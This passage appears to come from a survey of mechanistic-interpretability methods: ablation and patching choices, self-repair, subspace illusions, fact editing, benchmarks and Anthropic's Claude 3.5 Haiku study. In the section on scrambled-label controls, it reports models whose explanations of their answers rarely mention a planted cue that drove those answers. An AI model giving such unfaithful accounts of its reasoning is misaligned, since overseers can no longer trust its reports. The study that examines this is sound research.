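The choice of measure also determined which heads were detected. A head counted as detected if its patching effect was more than two standard deviations from the average. When effects were measured as changes in probability, the average was 0.003 and the standard deviation 0.015, so a harmful head had to score below −0.027. But on the corrupted prompts, the correct name for the original prompt had an average probability of only 0.03. Patching can't push a probability below zero, so the lowest possible average score was −0.03. One of the two Negative Name Mover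 Heads scored −0.022 and was missed. The logit difference has no such limit, and both heads were detected when it was used.

### One circuit, many faithfulness scores

Miller and colleagues examined how far results about whole circuits depend on the way the ablation is done. They listed six choices that any ablation test involves, including whether to ablate nodes or edges, which value to substitute, and whether to substitute it at every token position. They compared seven published studies and found that no two had made the same six choices.

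Wang and colleagues had scored their names circuit at 87% by mean-ablating nodes outside it, taking account of the token positions where each head was supposed to act. Miller and colleagues varied the method:

- Ablating edges instead of nodes gave substantially higher scores.
- Resample ablation generally gave lower scores than mean ablation.
- Ignoring token positions also lowered the scores.

The circuit scored above 100% or below 0% under some combinations. Ablating edges at specific positions matches the published hypothesis most closely, and it gave a median score well over 100%.

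A circuit's score also depends on whether researchers average the logit differences before or after calculating a percentage. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Averaging first gives 2 / 2.25, or about 89%. Averaging the percentages for each prompt gives (75% + 200%) / 2, or about 138%. Miller and colleagues found the same kind of gap in real data, along with a few prompts on which the circuit scored tens of thousands of per cent. A circuit can therefore match the model on average but not on many individual prompts.

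Researchers tested whether the details of an intervention could change which circuit is correct, using a tiny transformer that a tool called Tracr had compiled from a known program. At each position, the model outputs the fraction of characters so far that are "x". One of its edges carries only token positions, which the model needs but which are the same for every input. Zero ablation destroys this information, so the edge belongs in the circuit. Resampling replaces it with an identical copy, so the edge seems unnecessary.

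Conmy and colleagues had tested three discovery algorithms on this model and found that none fully recovered the circuit. The algorithms used resampling or approximations to it, but the circuit taken as correct was based on zero ablation. Once Miller and colleagues used resampling for both the algorithms and the reference circuit, and adapted two of the algorithms to work on edges, all three recovered the circuit perfectly.

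Miller and colleagues conclude that one cannot define the best circuit for a set of prompts without also choosing an ablation. Zero ablation suits a study of why GPT-2 small outputs a name at all, and mean ablation suits a study of which name it picks. Some scores therefore differ because they measure different things, but this justifies other differences poorly. For example, the names circuit's score also rose with the number of prompts used to calculate the mean, and averaging over more prompts does not change the model's task.

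### A hook that ablates the wrong thing

Two experimenters can agree on zero ablation and still run different interventions because of a small difference in their code. Huang (2026) investigates such a case in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*

Experimenters usually intervene with a hook, a piece of code that changes values at a chosen point in the forward pass. In GPT-2, an attention layer places its 12 heads' outputs side by side, 64 channels for each head, and multiplies the result by an output matrix. After that multiplication, every channel can contain contributions from all 12 heads. Blanking the third group of 64 channels in the layer's final output therefore does not zero out head 3, though it may seem the natural way to do so.

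A toy layer with two heads and one channel per head shows the difference. Suppose the heads output 3 and 1, and the matrix returns their sum and their difference:

| Intervention | Layer's output |
|---|---|
| None | (4, 2) |
| Zero the first head before mixing | (1, −1) |
| Zero the first channel after mixing | (0, 2) |

The last version removes part of both heads' contributions and leaves part of both.

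Huang compared the two hooks on a copying task in GPT-2 small. Each prompt gives four common words, then repeats the first three, and the model has to supply the fourth. Across the 144 heads, the effects measured with the two hooks had a correlation of 0.057. None of the five heads that seemed most important with one hook were in the top five with the other. In DistilGPT2, a smaller related model, the correlation was 0.001 and the top-five lists again had no heads in common.

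Huang found the faulty hook while auditing existing code. The result shows how badly this mistake can mislead researchers, but not how many published studies contain it. Finding that out would require checking their code.

### Floors, ceilings and matched controls

With the hook corrected, Huang considered which measure to use. GPT-2 small got 99.5% of the copying prompts right and 0.0% of a set of simple additions. Accuracy can't fall below zero, so it couldn't show whether an ablation harmed the additions. When accuracy is near 100%, it can show a large loss but may miss a smaller one. If an ablation lowers the right word's probability from 0.9 to 0.6, the model still ranks that word first and its accuracy doesn't change.

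Huang therefore used the log-probability of the right answer, which falls by about 0.41 in that example. Log-probability has no lower limit, so it also avoids the problem Zhang and Nanda found with ordinary probability. But unlike the logit difference, it depends on every other word the model might produce.

Ranking 144 heads will always put five at the top, even if the differences between them are due to chance. To guard against this selection effect, Huang chose the top five using half of the 200 copying prompts and measured their effects on the other half. Huang then compared them with 1,000 random sets of five heads, and with another 1,000 sets that had the same number of heads from each layer as the selected set but excluded those heads.

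| Heads ablated, one at a time | Average fall in log-probability |
|---|---|
| Selected five | 0.412 |
| Random sets | 0.029 |
| Sets matched by layer | 0.051 |

None of the random sets had as large an effect as the selected heads, and the estimated p-value was 0.001 against either control. An average fall of 0.412 means the right word lost about a third of its probability. The ranking of all 144 heads was very similar in the two halves of the data (Spearman correlation 0.974). This is good evidence that ablating these five heads harms copying more than ablating arbitrary heads does.

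The heads may still matter for almost any text. To check, Huang subtracted each set's effect on the additions from its effect on copying. The selected heads scored 0.139, while the random sets averaged 0.011 (p = 0.078). This was suggestive, so Huang committed in advance to one larger run with 500 prompts per task. The score fell to 0.056 and the p-value rose to 0.274. In DistilGPT2, however, the selected heads had a significantly larger effect on copying (p = 0.001).

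A p-value of 0.274 doesn't show that the GPT-2 heads are general-purpose. The additions are also a limited comparison, since a model that never gets them right may have no working addition mechanism to damage. But the experiment doesn't justify calling these five heads copying heads. Four of them are in the first two layers, where many later computations could depend on them, and Huang makes no claim about what they compute. The study used only one division of the prompts and only zero ablation, which may have produced some of the measured effect by pushing the model off-distribution.

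### When later layers compensate

Suppose that a head adds 2.0 to the right answer's logit. When an experimenter ablates it, later heads add 1.4 that they weren't adding before, so the logit falls by only 0.6. Rushing and Nanda measure this *self-repair* as

self-repair = change in logit − change in the head's direct effect = −0.6 − (−2.0) = 1.4

Wang and colleagues encountered the problem when removing all three Name Mover Heads barely affected GPT-2 small. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found it in another model and on another task. They gave a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family 1,209 factual prompts and resample-ablated each layer in turn. For most prompts and layers, ablation did less damage than the loss of the layer's direct effect alone would have done. They had expected it to do at least as much, since ablation might also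 disrupt later layers. In the middle layers, compensation restored about 70% of the lost logit, the same share as in the example.

Wang and colleagues suggested that models learn backups because of dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network. But McGrath and colleagues found backups in a model trained without dropout, so it can't be a necessary cause.

Some of the apparent repair comes from a second mechanism. McGrath and colleagues found late MLP layers that push down the answer favoured by earlier layers. When an experimenter removes the component that promoted the answer, these layers push down less. With the same invented numbers, backup and erasure look like this:

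| Case | Head adds | Later components add | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backup, intact | 2.0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Backup, head ablated | 0 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Erasure, intact | 2.0 | −1.4 | 0.6 |
| Erasure, head ablated | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The logit falls by 0.6 in both cases, but for different reasons. In the first, the head supplied the full 2.0 on the intact run, and the backups contributed only after it was ablated. In the second, later layers were already cancelling most of the head's contribution on the intact run. Freezing every later component gives 2.0 in both cases, so it doesn't distinguish them either. To tell the cases apart, the experimenter has to record what the later components contribute before and after the ablation.

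A small ablation effect is therefore weak evidence that a component is unimportant. If the backups had restored all 2.0, ablation would have shown no effect. The model would not have needed the head, even though the head supplied all 2.0 on the original run. Anyone claiming that a head is necessary should state whether later components could change in response to the ablation.

Rushing and Nanda extended the work to single heads and to text from the models' training data. They found self-repair in models of several families and sizes, but it was rarely complete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it overcorrected, so removing a helpful head improved the prediction. Changes in the normalisation factor offset roughly 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat this figure as only a rough guide. This kind of repair is a side effect of scaling and requires no backup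 mechanism.

Much of the repair in the last MLP layer came from a few neurons that had been opposing the head, though these neurons varied with the prompt. Rushing and Nanda speculate that many components correct whatever error remains in the answer built up so far in the residual stream. A backup head would then act whenever earlier heads had left an error uncorrected. They also note evidence against this idea, including that induction heads don't seem to be repaired.

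These findings on self-repair, in which other components compensate for a removed one, are fairly reassuring for circuit discovery. A few components usually matter far more than the rest, so a search will seldom miss an important one even if repair hides much of its effect. It is more likely to miss borderline components. On a narrow set of prompts, repair can also be complete, and a search that removes components one at a time would then discard a head that the intact model uses.

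### Confidence intervals for a stated intervention

Huang's controls compare a few heads with chance, but other researchers have proposed statistical methods for whole circuits. Shi and colleagues (2024) developed hypothesis tests for circuits to help determine whether circuits are a sensible way to describe a network. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) puts confidence intervals around the scores that researchers already report.

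In Asiaee's method, the researcher first defines the score as an average over two stated distributions, one of inputs and one of interventions. Researchers often check results while an experiment runs and stop when the results look convincing, but an ordinary 95% interval assumes that they fixed the number of runs in advance. Asiaee uses intervals that remain valid whenever the researcher stops.

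The more efficient version works like a series of bets. For each possible value m of the true average, an imaginary gambler starts with 1 unit of money and bets on whether the next score will be above or below m. If m is correct, the game is fair, and the chance that the gambler's money ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The researcher rules out every m for which the money reaches 20, and the remaining values form a 95% interval. If the scores vary little, the researcher can rule out wrong values quickly.

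Asiaee tested circuits of 3 to 13 heads on the names task. Patching their clean values into corrupted runs restored 96% to 97% of the logit difference on average. After 2,000 runs, the betting method gave a margin of error of about 0.005, compared with 0.070 for a standard method that doesn't account for how much the scores vary. It took only 102 runs to certify that the 13-head circuit restored at least 90%.

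These narrow intervals don't change what the score measures. The circuit of three Name Mover Heads restored 96.4%, but that includes the results of earlier heads' computations. Asiaee also counts any prompt's score above 100% as 100% and any below 0% as 0%, so the average doesn't show the extreme scores that worried Miller and colleagues.

The choice of intervention distribution can matter much more than the margin of error. In a second experiment, Asiaee compressed a small network that recognises handwritten digits, made matching swaps of internal values in the compressed and original versions, and measured how often the two still agreed. Each value had a probability p of being swapped. The best compressed version agreed with the original 99% of the time when p was 0.1 and 69% when p was 0.5. Both figures are correct, and there is no statistical way to determine which swaps a claim of fidelity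 should cover.

At p = 0.5, fidelity also depended on the measure. It was 0.674 when Asiaee compared the networks' final predictions and 0.578 when he compared their full probability distributions, and the intervals did not overlap. With milder swaps, the measure made no detectable difference. Asiaee recommends reporting results for weak and strong interventions together, and notes that the method estimates a chosen quantity and does not show that the explanation has captured the right causal structure.

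### Comparing methods on the same terms

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) address this problem with *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which gives everyone the same prompts, counterfactual prompts for patching, and measures. It also keeps a private test set. The tasks are the names task, arithmetic, and two kinds of multiple-choice question, and the models range from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1 8B.

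One track scores methods for finding circuits. Each method produces circuits at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's edges to all of them. Using a faithfulness score like Hanna and colleagues', in which 1 matches the full model, Mueller and colleagues then calculate two areas:

- The *circuit performance ratio* is the area under the curve of faithfulness against size. It rewards methods that find components that help with the task.
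- The *circuit–model distance* is the area between that curve and 1. It also penalises circuits that do better than the model, so a method has to find harmful components too.

If a method's circuits scored 0.7 over half the range of sizes and 1.3 over the other half, the first measure would be a perfect-looking 1.0, but the distance would be 0.3. Here are some of the distances, where lower is better:

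| Method | Names, GPT-2 small | Names, Qwen-2.5 | Hard science questions, Llama-3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random circuits | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Real patch of every edge | 0.02 | 0.49 | – |
| Attribution patching, mean ablation | 0.28 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| Attribution patching, counterfactual prompts | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| The same with integrated gradients over inputs | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.22 |

The last method, from Hanna and colleagues, did best overall, though not on every task. Real patches did surprisingly badly on Qwen. Mueller and colleagues ran these patches on fewer examples because they take so long. Also, the effect of removing edges one at a time may not predict the effect of removing many together.

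Methods that searched with counterfactual prompts generally beat those that used mean ablation, but the benchmark also tests circuits with counterfactual prompts. Miller and colleagues' results would lead one to expect this, and it doesn't make counterfactual patching better for every purpose. The distance also gives large circuits a lot of weight. Circuits with at least half the edges make up half the area, while those with under a tenth of the edges, the only ones small enough for people to study, make up about a tenth.

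Mueller and colleagues also trained a model to contain a known circuit for the names task, so they could check the edges directly. On this test, 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The overall winner scored 0.71, while attribution patching with mean ablation scored 0.78. A variant that applies integrated gradients to activations did best, with 0.81, and real patches scored 0.28. The method that best reproduces a model's behaviour was therefore not the best at recovering the known circuit, though one specially trained model isn't enough to determine which method is best.

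The other track uses interchange interventions to test methods for locating a variable from a proposed algorithm. Distributed alignment search generally did best, and features from sparse autoencoders were no better than ordinary neurons. On simple multiple-choice questions in Llama-3.1, for example, average accuracy for the position of the right option was 78% with alignment search, 57% with selected neurons and 56% with autoencoder features. When the variable was the carried 1 in two-digit addition, every method did poorly, with results at chance for Gemma-2. Using the same interventions for every method makes these failures comparable, but it doesn't show whether the methods all missed the carried 1 or the model adds without one.

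## Whether a successful intervention singles out one mechanism

Even when researchers agree on the ablation, the prompts and the measure, they can disagree about what a successful intervention shows. A patch may change a model's answer exactly as an explanation predicts, even though the model normally reaches its answer another way. To conclude that the explanation is right, researchers also have to rule out other mechanisms that would produce the same change.

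### A patch that opens a new route

The problem is easiest to see when an experimenter patches a single direction in a component's activations instead of the whole component. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that such a patch can work by sending information along a route the model doesn't normally use.

Suppose part of a network holds two numbers. The first varies from prompt to prompt, but no later layer uses it. The second determines the output, but it is 0 on every prompt. On prompt A the pair is (2, 0), and on prompt B it is (0, 0). An experimenter now patches from A into B along the diagonal, v = (1, 1)/√2. The rule for patching along a direction of length 1 is

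patched = B's values + (v · A's values − v · B's values) v

Here v · (2, 0) = √2 and v · (0, 0) = 0, so the patched pair is √2 × (1, 1)/√2 = (1, 1). The other possible patches give:

| What the experimenter copies from A into B | Patched pair | Output |
|---|---|---|
| The first number | (2, 0) | 0 |
| The second number | (0, 0) | 0 |
| Both numbers | (2, 0) | 0 |
| The part along the diagonal | (1, 1) | 1 |

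Only the diagonal patch changes the output. The first number differs between the prompts but doesn't affect the output. The patch adds half of that difference to the second number, which does affect the output but normally doesn't vary between the prompts. Makelov and colleagues call the first direction *causally disconnected* and the second *dormant*. Someone who saw only the change in output would conclude that the network stores the difference along the diagonal and uses it.

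Each MLP layer in the transformer GPT-2 small has 3,072 hidden values, which a matrix maps down to 768. At least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden space therefore have no effect on the layer's output, though activations can vary along them from prompt to prompt.

Makelov and colleagues looked for the effect in the names task. The S-Inhibition Heads send the Name Mover Heads information about where the repeated name first occurred, and Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search to find a direction that carries this information. They searched the hidden activations of the MLP in layer 8, just after the S-Inhibition Heads, and the residual stream after that layer. Wang and colleagues had found no significant contribution from that MLP. The table gives the share of the logit difference that each patch removed. A share above 100% means that the wrong name has the higher logit on average.

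| What the experimenters patched | MLP layer | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| All the activations | −8% | 123.6% |
| The direction that the search found | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| That direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The disconnected part alone | 0% | 13.9% |

(No direction in the residual stream is disconnected from every later component. In that column, the "disconnected part" is whatever the three Name Mover Heads' queries can't read.)

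The MLP results match the two-number example. Patching the whole layer slightly increased the model's preference for the right name, but patching one direction within it removed almost half of that preference. Most of this effect disappeared when the researchers removed the direction's disconnected part, which can't influence the output. The residual stream results barely depended on the disconnected part.

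The directions also worked on new names and sentence templates, so the search had not simply overfitted to its examples. When the researchers replaced the MLP's weights with random matrices, they found a direction with an even stronger effect. Random weights contain no learned information about names, so a successful patch doesn't show that the trained layer contains any.

Makelov and colleagues expect to find illusory directions in most MLP layers that lie between two communicating components. An illusory direction requires only that the MLP's activations vary with the signal and that the MLP can write in the direction that the later component reads. The first condition holds because the signal passes through the residual stream, and the second usually holds. The researchers recommend searching in the residual stream, because everything at that position has to pass through it. They also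 recommend checking more than the final output. For example, their residual-stream direction had a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction that most strongly shifts the Name Mover Heads' attention between the two names, compared with about 0.03 expected for random directions.

### The reply and the remaining dispute

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". They point out that activations naturally vary in directions that later layers ignore, so a direction the network uses may partly overlap with those directions. A patch therefore isn't necessarily spurious just because removing the overlap weakens it.

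Wu and colleagues illustrate this with a toy network from the original paper. It turns an input x into three hidden values, (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second plus the third, which equals x. Makelov and colleagues treat the third value as the real carrier of x and the diagonal between the first two as illusory. Wu and colleagues split the third value's direction, (0, 0, 1), into a part that can't affect the output, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a remainder, (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching the third value from x = 5 into x = 1 gives an output of 5. Patching with the remainder alone gives 1.8, only a fifth of the change, so the supposedly faithful direction seems to fail the test for illusions.

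The calculation doesn't rescale the remainder, which has a length of only about 0.45, to the length of 1 that the patching rule requires. With rescaling, the hidden values become (1, 1.6, 1.8) and the output is 2 × 1.6 + 1.8 = 5, which is the full effect. Wu and colleagues say in a footnote that rescaling would make the loss larger, but here it removes the loss. The test still doesn't rule out the illusory diagonal, which also passes because its remainder points in exactly the same direction. Only one direction can affect the toy network's single output, so the network is too simple to show whether the test works on an MLP layer with 768 outputs.

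The two groups agree on the main measurements in GPT-2 small. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, swaps along the MLP direction produced the predicted name 4% of the time, compared with 70% for the residual stream. They interpret the 4% as a failure to find anything, so there would be no illusion to explain. They also object to measuring success by the logit difference, because it can halve without changing the answer, as it does when the right name's probability falls from 0.505 to 0.5025.

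That example is correct, but it differs greatly from the case in dispute. GPT-2 small starts with average odds of about 33 to 1 in favour of the right name, and removing 46.7% of the logit difference lowers them to between 6 and 7 to 1. Makelov and colleagues add that several components often contribute to the same task, so three shifts of this size would together change the answer. The patch therefore does affect the model, but a 4% success rate would be weak evidence that the MLP holds the name's position.

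Wu and colleagues have a stronger objection to a second experiment, on factual recall in GPT-2 XL. Makelov and colleagues fitted a separate direction to each pair of facts, such as the locations of the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum, and tested it on the same pair. Such a direction only has to make the model return the other prompt's answer and may not work for any other fact. The experiment shows how easily a search can find a misleading direction when it has one example to fit, but it is much weaker evidence about directions that researchers have tested on new facts.

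The remaining dispute is partly about what counts as a mechanism. The MLP might contain two signals about the name's position that normally cancel each other out. Patching one signal would then have an effect even though patching the whole layer would not. Makelov and colleagues concede that they can't rule this out, but they find it unlikely because near-perfect cancellation should be rare and because the effect also appeared with random weights. They also assume that heads and MLP layers are meaningful units. If researchers may freely mix activations from different components, a change of coordinates can make an illusory direction look like the real one. Wu and colleagues regard these alternative descriptions as facts about the network that a good method should discover.

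In their survey of sparse autoencoders, Lamsiyah and colleagues side with Makelov and colleagues. In Lin and Liu's terms, the MLP patch violates pathway exclusivity because it activates a normally dormant pathway.

### Where a model holds a fact and where to edit it

Researchers have also used permanent changes to a model's weights to confirm where it stores a fact. Meng and colleagues used a method called causal tracing to argue that GPT models recall facts in early-to-middle MLP layers. They then built ROME, which edits facts by changing an MLP layer in that range. ROME worked well, which seemed to support the claim about where facts are stored. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) checked whether causal tracing results and editing success agreed for individual facts.

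Causal tracing is a form of activation patching. For the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of", the experimenter adds random noise to the words "Space Needle", which lowers the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. They then restore the clean activations at a few neighbouring layers. The tracing effect is the share of the lost probability that this recovers. It measures how much information about the answer those activations carry.

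ROME changes a matrix in one MLP layer so that the model gives a chosen false answer. Hase and colleagues scored each edit by how much of the possible increase in the false answer's probability it achieved:

(probability after − probability before) / (1 − probability before)

An edit that raised the probability from 0.1 to 0.91 would score 0.81 / 0.9, or 90%. The score measures whether changing that layer can change the model's output.

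Hase and colleagues compared the two scores at nine layers of GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, for 652 facts that it states correctly. If editing works best where the model stores a fact, facts with a large tracing effect at a layer should be easier to edit there. The correlation was near zero at most layers and slightly negative (−0.13) at layer 6, ROME's default for this model. The choice of which layer to edit explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

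ROME scored above 96% on average at every tested layer but the last, so there was little variation left for tracing to explain. But the finding also held when Hase and colleagues tried four editing methods on five kinds of edit, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. The choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. Tracing was most clearly related to editing success when they edited the model to give the right answer despite noise in the subject, a task of little practical use that closely imitates causal tracing. The main result was the same when they located facts by zeroing activations instead of adding noise, so it doesn't depend on the problems with noise that Zhang and Nanda found.

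Hase and colleagues think causal tracing shows where activations carry information about a fact during a run, while editing shows where changing the weights can alter the answer. They don't conclude that causal tracing is wrong. They suggest that an edit in one layer can override information that has built up in others. Their evidence comes from two models and short English prompts with factual answers, so the results may differ for larger models or other kinds of knowledge.

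Makelov and colleagues offer an explanation for this. In layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, they could closely approximate a ROME edit by intervening along a single direction in the MLP's hidden activations. When they removed the disconnected part of that direction, every edit score fell below 0.001. An edit can therefore create a new route through a layer whether or not the fact was stored there. This is fine if the aim is to change the answer, but it makes a successful edit poor evidence of where the fact was stored.

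### Several explanations of one network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues tested whether better experiments would eliminate the wrong explanations until only one remained. They trained very small networks on Boolean functions, whose inputs and outputs are all true or false, so that they could list and check every candidate explanation.

More than one explanation remained possible at every stage. Several circuits reproduced the same network's behaviour, and a single circuit could have several interpretations. Several algorithms passed the interchange tests perfectly, and the same algorithm could match different parts of the network.

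A simple function shows where the alternatives come from. "Exactly one of A and B is true" has at least two natural descriptions:

- (A or B) and not (A and B)
- (A and not B) or (B and not A)

The two algorithms give the same outputs on all four inputs, so outputs can't separate them. But their intermediate steps differ, so swapping internal values might separate them. If the network carries out only one set of steps, the other algorithm should fail the test. However, a network with spare neurons may contain values that fit both, and Méloux and colleagues found that interchange tests did not reliably narrow the candidates to one algorithm. Their networks were tiny, so the experiment doesn't show how many explanations would fit a language model's behaviour. Larger models can be tested on more varied inputs, which could rule out some explanations, but they also have far more candidate explanations,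 and nobody can list them all.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter et al., 2025) proves that, under fairly mild assumptions, one can align any network perfectly with any algorithm if the map from the network's activations to the algorithm's variables can be of any complexity. Distributed alignment search is more restricted because it only rotates the activations.

For example, suppose a location stores the numbers 2 and 3 separately, and a researcher claims that it holds their sum. A flexible map can add the numbers and output 5. If the researcher changes the sum to 9, the map can convert the 9 back into a pair such as 4 and 5, and a later layer that adds the pair will give the predicted answer. The claim passes the test because the map did the addition. Sutter and colleagues also reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on the names task using language models with random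 weights. Those models can't do the task, so the score reflects the map's flexibility.

Researchers can restrict the maps, for example to rotations. A map that can't add two numbers can't do the addition itself and make it look as if the network did. But this assumes that networks store variables in a form that simple maps can read, and a search could miss a variable stored in a more complicated way. Sutter and colleagues argue that once researchers give up linear maps, they have no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow in exchange for accuracy. Researchers can at least use an untrained network as a baseline. If the same kind of map fits it just as well, the fit is no evidence of what the model learned in training.

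Researchers can also accept that several explanations are correct. Wu and colleagues take this view of the toy network in the subspace dispute, comparing it to x − x + x, which copies x in two ways. Méloux and colleagues discuss requiring only that an explanation predict or control behaviour, but also consider stricter criteria for researchers who think understanding requires a single answer. Joshi and colleagues would report the whole equivalence class of surviving explanations.

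Whether an intervention needs to single out one explanation depends on how the result will be used. If every explanation consistent with the result implies that a certain edit will stop a model from giving dangerous advice, a developer can make the edit without choosing between them. But if one implies that the edit will fail on prompts in another language, the developer needs an experiment to distinguish it from the others.

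### A control with scrambled labels

Researchers can rule out one important group of rival explanations, without listing every explanation, by repeating an intervention with the supposed variable removed and everything else kept as similar as possible. *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) applied this idea to the explanations that models give of their own answers.

The study planted a known cause by stating in the prompt, before a multiple-choice question, that a domain expert had concluded that a particular wrong option was correct. Across 2,116 questions, this cue raised the rate at which three models chose the named option by 64 to 68 percentage points. When asked why they had chosen it, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B mentioned the cue less than 2% of the time, and Qwen3-8B mentioned it 6.4% of the time. A model might still use the cue internally while producing an explanation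 that omits it, so Eftekharizadeh looked for three signs of this in the activations.

One sign of a single mechanism is that a few components carry most of the cue's effect on the explanation. On one set of questions, the top components recovered 2.42 times as much of the effect as random components of the same type in the same layers. On a separate set, the ratio was 1.85, below the required 2.0, and the effect was too small compared with its spread.

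Patching activations from the answering run into the explaining run moved the model's predictions by 0.194 on the study's scale. But patching in activations from a run in which the cue named a different wrong option moved them by 0.189. Almost all of the effect therefore came from inserting activations from another run, regardless of which option the cue had named.

The remaining sign is that one can recover the cue from a direction in the activations. In Llama-3.2-3B, the fitted directions explained about 95% of the variation between cues on new questions. Eftekharizadeh then erased the relevant direction at the last token of the question and measured how far the next-word probabilities moved towards those for a different cue. On a scale where changing the cue in the prompt counts as 100%, erasing the direction moved them by 0.28%, the largest effect across the three main models.

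Two controls tested whether this small effect depended on the cue. The first used a random direction with the same statistical spread as the model's activations, and the cue direction had a clearly larger effect in all three repetitions. For the second, Eftekharizadeh scrambled the option labels separately for each question and fitted a direction with the same procedure. With edits of about the same size, this scrambled direction reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect, which would leave only 24% to 39% dependent on which option the cue had named. The rule fixed before the test required the scrambled direction's share to be reliably below half, so the cue direction failed this control.

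If the random direction had been the only control, the result would have looked specific to the cue. The scrambled control isn't perfect either, because scrambling also changed which pairs of options the fitting procedure compared. The failure also doesn't show that the explanation ignores the cue, because the cue's text was still in the prompt and could have affected the explanation by a route that the edit didn't change. Eftekharizadeh therefore counts the failures as "not established".

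One result did pass, in a fourth model, Llama-3.2-1B. Replacing the activation along the cue direction with its value under a different cue moved the predictions by 0.047% of the full change, reliably more than either control, a scrambled direction and a random one. But the edits along the cue direction were nearly three times as large as those along the scrambled direction and about twelve times as large as those along the random one, and a larger edit could have a larger effect whatever the direction represents. The answer under discussion also stayed the same throughout, so changing the option that the expert named changed whether the expert agreed with that answer. The model might have been responding to the disagreement rather than to the option named.

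Eftekharizadeh reported the pass along with both confounds and left the rule unchanged. Results from the same model also show why the study kept separate test questions. Erasing the cue direction had a small but statistically clear effect on the questions used to settle the design, but no effect distinguishable from zero on the test questions.

### Models with a known or simpler mechanism

Disputes about how an ordinary model works are hard to settle because nobody knows the right answer. Tracr, a compiler introduced by Lindner and colleagues in 2023, avoids this problem by translating a short program into the weights of a transformer. Its users know what each component does because they wrote the program.

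Compiled models are good at exposing failures. If a method can't recover a known program, there is little reason to trust it elsewhere. Success is weaker evidence, because compiled weights are much tidier than trained ones and may lack components with many unrelated jobs, or backups that take over after an ablation. The reference circuit also needs to be chosen carefully, because Miller and colleagues found that the correct circuit can depend on the type of ablation.

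InterpBench, by Gupta and colleagues (2024), uses more realistic weights. They train transformers to implement a chosen circuit, making interchange interventions during training and penalising the network when its output differs from that of the algorithm the circuit implements. They also penalise components outside the circuit for affecting the output, which makes it harder for a second mechanism to perform the same task. The known circuit for the names task in the MIB benchmark comes from a model of this kind. Ordinary training has no such penalty, so a language model can develop the overlapping mechanisms that these models are trained to avoid.

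OpenAI's *Weight-sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits* (2025) describes the sparse models that Gao cites in defence of full reverse engineering. The models learn to predict text as usual, without anyone choosing their mechanisms in advance. But training forces most of their weights to be zero, so each neuron has only a few connections. The researchers then remove all parts of the model that aren't needed for a given task.

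In one task, the model has to close a string in Python code with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. One neuron in an early MLP layer detects the opening quotation mark, and another in the same layer detects whether it is single or double. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the mark and copies the second to the end of the string. The circuit still does the task when the researchers ablate the rest of the model, and the model fails when they remove the circuit's few connections. Because the circuit has so few connections, far fewer other mechanisms could be operating within it.

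This is strong evidence about the sparse model, but an ordinary model might close strings in a different way. The researchers therefore trained *bridges* that translate between the activations of a sparse model and an existing dense one, so that changing a readable feature in the sparse model produces a corresponding change in the dense model. They describe these results as preliminary. A bridge is also a learned map, so a good match could partly reflect the bridge's flexibility, as it did with Sutter and colleagues' maps. The researchers also had difficulty keeping the circuits interpretable in models with more than tens of millions of non-zero weights.

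## What has been shown about deployed models

Compiled and weight-sparse models let researchers check their methods against a mechanism they already understand, but nobody relies on these models for real work. One of the most detailed attempts to explain a model that people do use is Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025), which studied Claude 3.5 Haiku. Anthropic had released the model in October 2024 and still had it in production when the study came out in March 2025.

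The researchers drew attribution graphs, then tested them by changing features in Haiku itself. Their patching method guarantees some of the effects on later features, so they relied most on changes to Haiku's output. They also fixed the labels and groupings of features before measuring the effects of any intervention, so they couldn't relabel a feature to suit a result.

### Dallas, Texas, Austin

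Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might first identify the state as Texas and then find its capital, or it might have memorised the answer from a similar sentence. In the graph, features for Dallas excite features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to promote "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues conclude that Haiku takes both steps but also uses a shortcut.

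Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but had little effect on the features for saying a capital, and Haiku named other state capitals. Suppressing the "capital" features weakened the features for saying a capital but not the Texas features. Each experiment served as a control for the other, because general damage to the model would have weakened both sets of features.

In the strongest test, the researchers suppressed the Texas features on the Dallas prompt and inserted California features from a matching prompt about Oakland. Haiku answered "Sacramento". Many kinds of damage could stop a model from saying "Austin", but few would make it name the capital of the state the researchers had chosen. Features for places that aren't US states had to be inserted more strongly, and the researchers suggest that this is because they fit less naturally into the mechanism.

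The swap doesn't show how much the shortcut contributes on an ordinary run, since the researchers chose the strength of the intervention. The result also fits more than one explanation of the second step. Haiku might look up the capital of California, or the California features might raise the scores of everything Californian while other features raise the scores of every capital, giving "Sacramento" the highest total.

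### Planning a rhyme

Haiku also completed a couplet, following "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active on the line break, before Haiku had written any of the second line. Lindsey and colleagues had expected Haiku to choose a rhyming word only when it reached the end of the line.

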